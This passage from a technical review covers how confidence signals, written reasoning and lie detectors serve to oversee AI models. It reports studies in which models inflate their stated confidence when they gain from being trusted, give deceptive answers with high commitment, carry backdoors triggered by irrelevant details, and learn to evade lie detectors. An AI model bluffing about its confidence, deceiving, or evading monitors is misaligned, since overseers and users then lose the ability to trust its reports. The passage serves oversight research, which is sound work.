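Ten samples also give a very coarse score, with no possible value between 0.9 and 1. Yet in the example of the balanced test set above, raising the score from 0.9 to 0.9999 raises the probability of harm from 0.09% to 50%. Telling such scores apart by counting verdicts would take thousands of samples per action. A token probability can be that precise after one check, but it still has to be calibrated.

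The measured benefits of repetition can be small. In Jung and colleagues' cascade, going from one simulated annotator to five increased the cost more than fourfold, but the share of pairs it could judge rose only from 60.9% to 63.2%. Measuring the acting model's own uncertainty this way requires extra sampling at every step, so sampling ten alternatives at each step of a 50-step task would require 500 extra generations. In *LEASH*, Wang and colleagues give this repeated sampling as a reason to use internal states, which the small model computes anyway.

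### Written reasoning

A monitor can also read the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. This complements uncertainty scores because it can reveal what a confident agent is trying to do. If an agent writes "these are the only backups, but deleting them will free enough space", the monitor has a reason to intervene, no matter how sure the agent is that the command will work.

This source of information is becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's tests of models before release, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

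OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some changes in network design made models better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies but expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

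Token probabilities can't fill this gap, because the probability an agent gives a command doesn't show why it chose that command. Monitors will have to rely more on actions. A monitor that reads both actions and reasoning may miss more as the reasoning becomes less informative, so a 90% detection rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

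## Experiments on confidence reports when the model gains from being trusted

A proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence only if the model gains nothing else from the number it reports. In a deferral system, a high number also gets the model's answer used. If training rewards the model for being used, for example because the developer counts completed tasks or returning users, honest reports may no longer receive the highest total reward.

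### When accuracy is not the only reward

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the system acts only on answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. The expected Brier score is 0.24 if the model honestly reports 0.6 and 0.28 if it reports 0.8. Inflating therefore worsens the expected score by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, so the model gains from inflating when the bonus for being used exceeds 0.04. More generally, with a bonus B and a cut-off t, the model gains from inflating its report to t whenever the true chance is below t but above t − √B. With a bonus of 0.09, it reports 0.8 for every answer with a true chance between 0.5 and 0.8.

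Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove that a cleverer approval rule can't remove this conflict. In their model, an agent knows its chance of success p and reports r. Under the Brier score, it maximizes

−(r − p)² + B × q(r),

where q(r) is the probability that the overseer approves a report of r. The overseer wants to approve exactly the cases where p is above some break-even point. If q is a straight line with slope b, the best report is p + Bb/2. Every report is then too high by the same amount, which the overseer can subtract. But a straight line raises approval gradually, so it lets through some bad cases and refuses some good ones. Only a rule with a jump or a bend can separate the two groups perfectly, and such a rule makes agents with different chances send the same report. The result holds for every strictly proper score.

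Lovén and Tarkoma propose tolerating the inflation and raising the approval threshold to compensate. If the break-even point is 0.4 and the bonus is 0.09, the overseer should approve reports of 0.7 or more, because (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09.

| True chance of success | Cost of reporting 0.7 | Best report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.7 | Approve |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.7 | Approve |
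| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.8 | Approve |

All the decisions are right, although many of the reports are false. The false reports don't matter to an overseer who only approves or refuses, but they can mislead a doctor who reads the 0.7 as a patient's risk, since the true figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

Raising the bar also stops working when the overseer needs high reliability, because no report can exceed 1. If the break-even point is 0.8, an agent with that confidence lowers its expected score by only 0.04 when it reports 1, so no bar is high enough for a larger bonus. With the break-even point of 0.95 from the earlier example of $100 errors and $5 deferrals, the limit is 0.0025. If the bonus exceeds the limit, the overseer can approve only a random share of the reports of 1, such as half of them when the break-even point is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.08. The logarithmic score has no such limit,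 because an agent that reports 1 without being certain faces an infinite expected penalty.

To set the threshold, the overseer must know how much the agent's training rewarded approval relative to accuracy, which even a developer may have to estimate. The model also covers only one decision, so the agent has no reputation to protect.

### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which nobody scores the report and the agent's only reason to be honest is its reputation. A user has a series of tasks, each worth $1 to her. She can do a task herself, which always works but costs $0.50 of effort, or delegate it to an agent for a fee of $0.10. Delegating is better for her if the agent's chance of success is above 60%, and that chance is 85% for an easy task and 15% for a hard one. The agent knows whether a task is easy or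 hard and reports one of the two numbers. It collects the fee even if it fails.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often its tasks are easy. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one maximizes its fees. The user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule after each report and each outcome. If she does a task herself, she never finds out whether the agent would have succeeded.

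Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game, because a strategic agent could gain by misreporting its confidence. If the user expects every agent to be honest, she takes a high report as proof that the task is easy. Since 15% of easy tasks fail, she attributes any failure to bad luck. An agent with a hard task can therefore report 85% confidence, take the fee and fail without harming its reputation.

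Once the user allows for bluffing, failures count against the agent. If its reputation is good enough to survive a failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end the user's trust, a bluff earns a fee now but loses the next fee with probability 0.85. An agent that puts a weight δ on the current round and 1 − δ on the next should always bluff when δ > 0.85(1 − δ), which means δ above about 0.46. Below that, it bluffs on only some hard tasks. A strategic agent can also gain by reporting too little confidence, which keeps the user from seeing it fail, but only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority. The proofs cover two rounds and exclude equilibria whose final round both players would prefer to replace with another.

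Arghal and colleagues put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in the agent's role. The prompt stated the rules, the user's beliefs and the true chance of success, so the model did not have to estimate its own ability. Across 100 combinations of beliefs and weights, the model claimed an 85% chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks and reported the true chance on 98% of the easy tasks.

The prompt also supplied the incentive, by describing the model as strategic, stating that its signal need not match its true chance, and instructing it to maximize its payoff. The experiment therefore shows that this model inflates its confidence when a prompt gives it a reason to, but not that deployed models have such a reason. Many of the honest reports were mistakes if the goal was to maximize the payoff. In 16 states where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on only 72% of those tasks.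 It seems to have underestimated the user's trust, since its stated payoffs implied a 68% chance that she would delegate after a high report, when in fact she always would. If this explains the honest reports, a model that predicted the user's behavior more accurately would bluff more. The bluffing rate also depended on the prompt's wording, and reached 86% of hard tasks under one alternative prompt.

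In a second experiment, the same model had to judge its own chances of answering correctly. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, both with a plain request for its confidence and as a player in the game. Some questions came up several times, which gave 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
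| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when stated confidence is at least 0.90 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled in the game, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not explain why the model got more questions wrong in the game, so the doubling overstates the effect of inflated reports. The bigger problem for deferral is that confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A system that acted on every answer given at least 0.90 confidence would have been wrong on 13% of them under the plain request and 26% in the game.

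A user can't fully correct for this even if she knows how often the model bluffs. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and the model bluffs at the rate measured in the first experiment. When the model reports high confidence, its chance of success is about 59.6%, just under the 60% that would justify delegating. She should then do everything herself, including the easy tasks that the model would probably have completed. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a trusting user who received the measured reports would lose 68% of what she would gain from an honest agent. Even if she understood the model's strategy perfectly, 71% of that loss would remain.

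These figures come from one model playing the first round against a simulated user, and the real questions covered only mathematics.

### Confidence in deceptive answers

In the game, the payoff depended directly on the confidence report. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) studied models that gave misleading answers when nothing depended on the report. With each answer, the model was asked to rate how likely the answer was to be correct (reported belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). A separate model read each answer and the reasoning behind it, and flagged attempts to mislead.

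In deceptive answers, commitment was higher than reported belief. When Qwen3-32B was prompted to give false answers that seemed honest on a set of ethical dilemmas, its commitment averaged 0.44 and its reported belief only 0.07. When it was also prompted to express the highest confidence it could justify, average commitment rose to 0.85, while average belief was 0.05.

Other scenarios put models under pressure without asking them to say anything false. Low reported belief still helped identify deceptive answers, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen on two sets of scenarios, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Commitment was a weaker signal for Qwen, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72. Deceptive answers are usually also wrong, so some of this success may come from detecting ordinary errors.

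Readers don't normally see reported belief. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers to the same prompt, human annotators said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. Training can widen the gap between commitment and reported belief. Fine-tuning Qwen on about 22,000 examples of unethical choices raised its commitment to deceptive answers by about 0.10 on two other test sets but hardly changed its reported belief.

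These results seem to conflict with *The Confidence Game*, where stated confidence was easy to corrupt. The most likely reason for the difference is that the models here were not penalized for reporting low belief. If a system began rejecting answers with low reported belief, models that gain from being used would have the same incentive to inflate their reports as gpt-oss-120b had.

Reported belief also failed to expose false answers from some models with a backdoor, a behaviour that training ties to a trigger. These models answered yes-or-no questions correctly until the prompt contained an irrelevant detail, such as a female name, and then gave the opposite answer. With that trigger, a Gemma and a Qwen model reported average beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers. For the Qwen model, reported belief, commitment and token probability all performed about as well as guessing, with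 AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. Asad and colleagues say these models behave as though they believe the false answers. The training may instead have taught them to endorse whatever they had just written. In either case, comparing the three scores would not have revealed the errors.

### Whether other signals are harder to distort

A model can write any number as its stated confidence, but it is less clear whether it could adjust its token probabilities or internal states in response to an incentive. Arghal and colleagues recorded only stated confidence, so their experiment doesn't show whether the other signals stayed accurate when the model overstated its confidence. The closest evidence comes from lie detection.

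*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared detectors on two kinds of lies. In the first, a prompt told the model to lie about facts it knew. In the second, the researchers had trained models to hide something. One of these models assumed that the user was a woman when it translated her text into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. Its written reasoning showed that it knew what it was hiding. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

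| Detector | Signal | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Token probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions asked after the answer | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Apollo probe | Internal state during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal state when answering "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The detector based on token probabilities therefore did no better than chance on trained lies. Some of these drops reflect badly placed thresholds. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it ranked answers much better than its balanced accuracy suggests. Training isn't the only cause of the drops either. The first two detectors also did poorly when a prompt, rather than training, made a model hide the user's gender, so they don't seem to suit this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the prompted version, which suggests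 that training weakened its signal.

A model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 at detecting trained lies. That score is inflated because the researchers had kept only lies visible in the reasoning. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

None of these models was trained against the detectors, and such training could make matters worse. Once a signal becomes part of the reward, training favours whatever improves the signal, whether or not the answer improves. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analysed methods that reward a model for high token probabilities or for agreeing with its own most common answer, without checking whether that answer is correct. All of these methods sharpen the model's existing preferences. Performance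 improved at first and later collapsed, and training failed badly where the model's initial confidence didn't match its accuracy.

The KL formula shows how strong this effect can be. In the earlier example, rewarding correctness raised an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.92. With the same β of 0.1, a reward of 1 for the most common answer, right or wrong, would raise that probability above 0.9999. Token probability and sampled agreement would then be nearly useless as warnings.

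Training against a lie detector is less predictable. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that models can learn to word deceptive answers so that the detector misses them. It concludes that such training is safest with a very accurate detector and a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a detector only to label training data, because using it as a direct penalty could teach evasion. That should reduce the pressure to evade the detector, but the model can still learn the detector's mistakes from the labels. The safest course is to keep at least one signal out of training and use it only for checking.

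### Remedies

The simplest protection is to grade a random sample of answers and compare their accuracy with the stated confidence. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the number of graded answers needed to detect confidence inflated by Δ grows as 1/Δ². If answers reported at 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, about 24 graded answers would put the gap at two standard errors. A gap of 2 percentage points would take about 2,400.

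The audit sample should include answers the system deferred. In the Confidence Game, the user learns nothing about the tasks she keeps, so an agent can hide its failures by under-reporting its confidence. In the mathematics experiment, a complete audit would have shown that answers with in-game reports of 0.90 or more were right only 74% of the time, but it would not have helped identify which new answers were wrong. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that the threat of losing autonomy after a bad audit might make honest reports worthwhile, but they leave the analysis of repeated interaction open.

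A more direct remedy is to make the agent's gain from approval independent of what it reports, which restores honest reporting. Taken literally, this would prevent the overseer from using the report at all. But a developer who controls the reward can get the same result by subtracting the exact value of approval from the agent's reward, which in practice means not rewarding the model for being used. If commercial pressure rules that out, giving accuracy more weight relative to use still reduces how much the model inflates its confidence.

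An overseer who can't change the training can at least leave the incentive out of the request for confidence. In the mathematics experiment, scores from the plain request, which did this, were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asad and colleagues also showed models their earlier answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions. Average reported belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for deceptive answers that no prompt had requested, and 0.77 to 0.81 for other answers. Neither method would help if training had already taught the model to inflate its confidence everywhere. A separate monitor whose training never rewarded approval avoids that problem, as long as it can judge the answers.

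Comparing several signals can reveal distortion that any one of them would miss. Under a fixed confidence threshold, inflated reports cluster exactly at the cut-off, and an overseer can look for that spike. In the mathematics experiment, 56% of the reports in the game were exactly 1.0, which looked suspicious even without other signals. But combining signals into a single score is hard. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that a fixed mixture of confidence signals didn't carry over from one family of models to another, and that switching between equivalent wordings of the confidence question could change which answers passed a threshold. It recommends using confidence to decide which answers to verify by outside means. Conflicting signals are a good reason to verify an answer, but the backdoored Qwen model shows that verification can still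 be necessary when signals agree.
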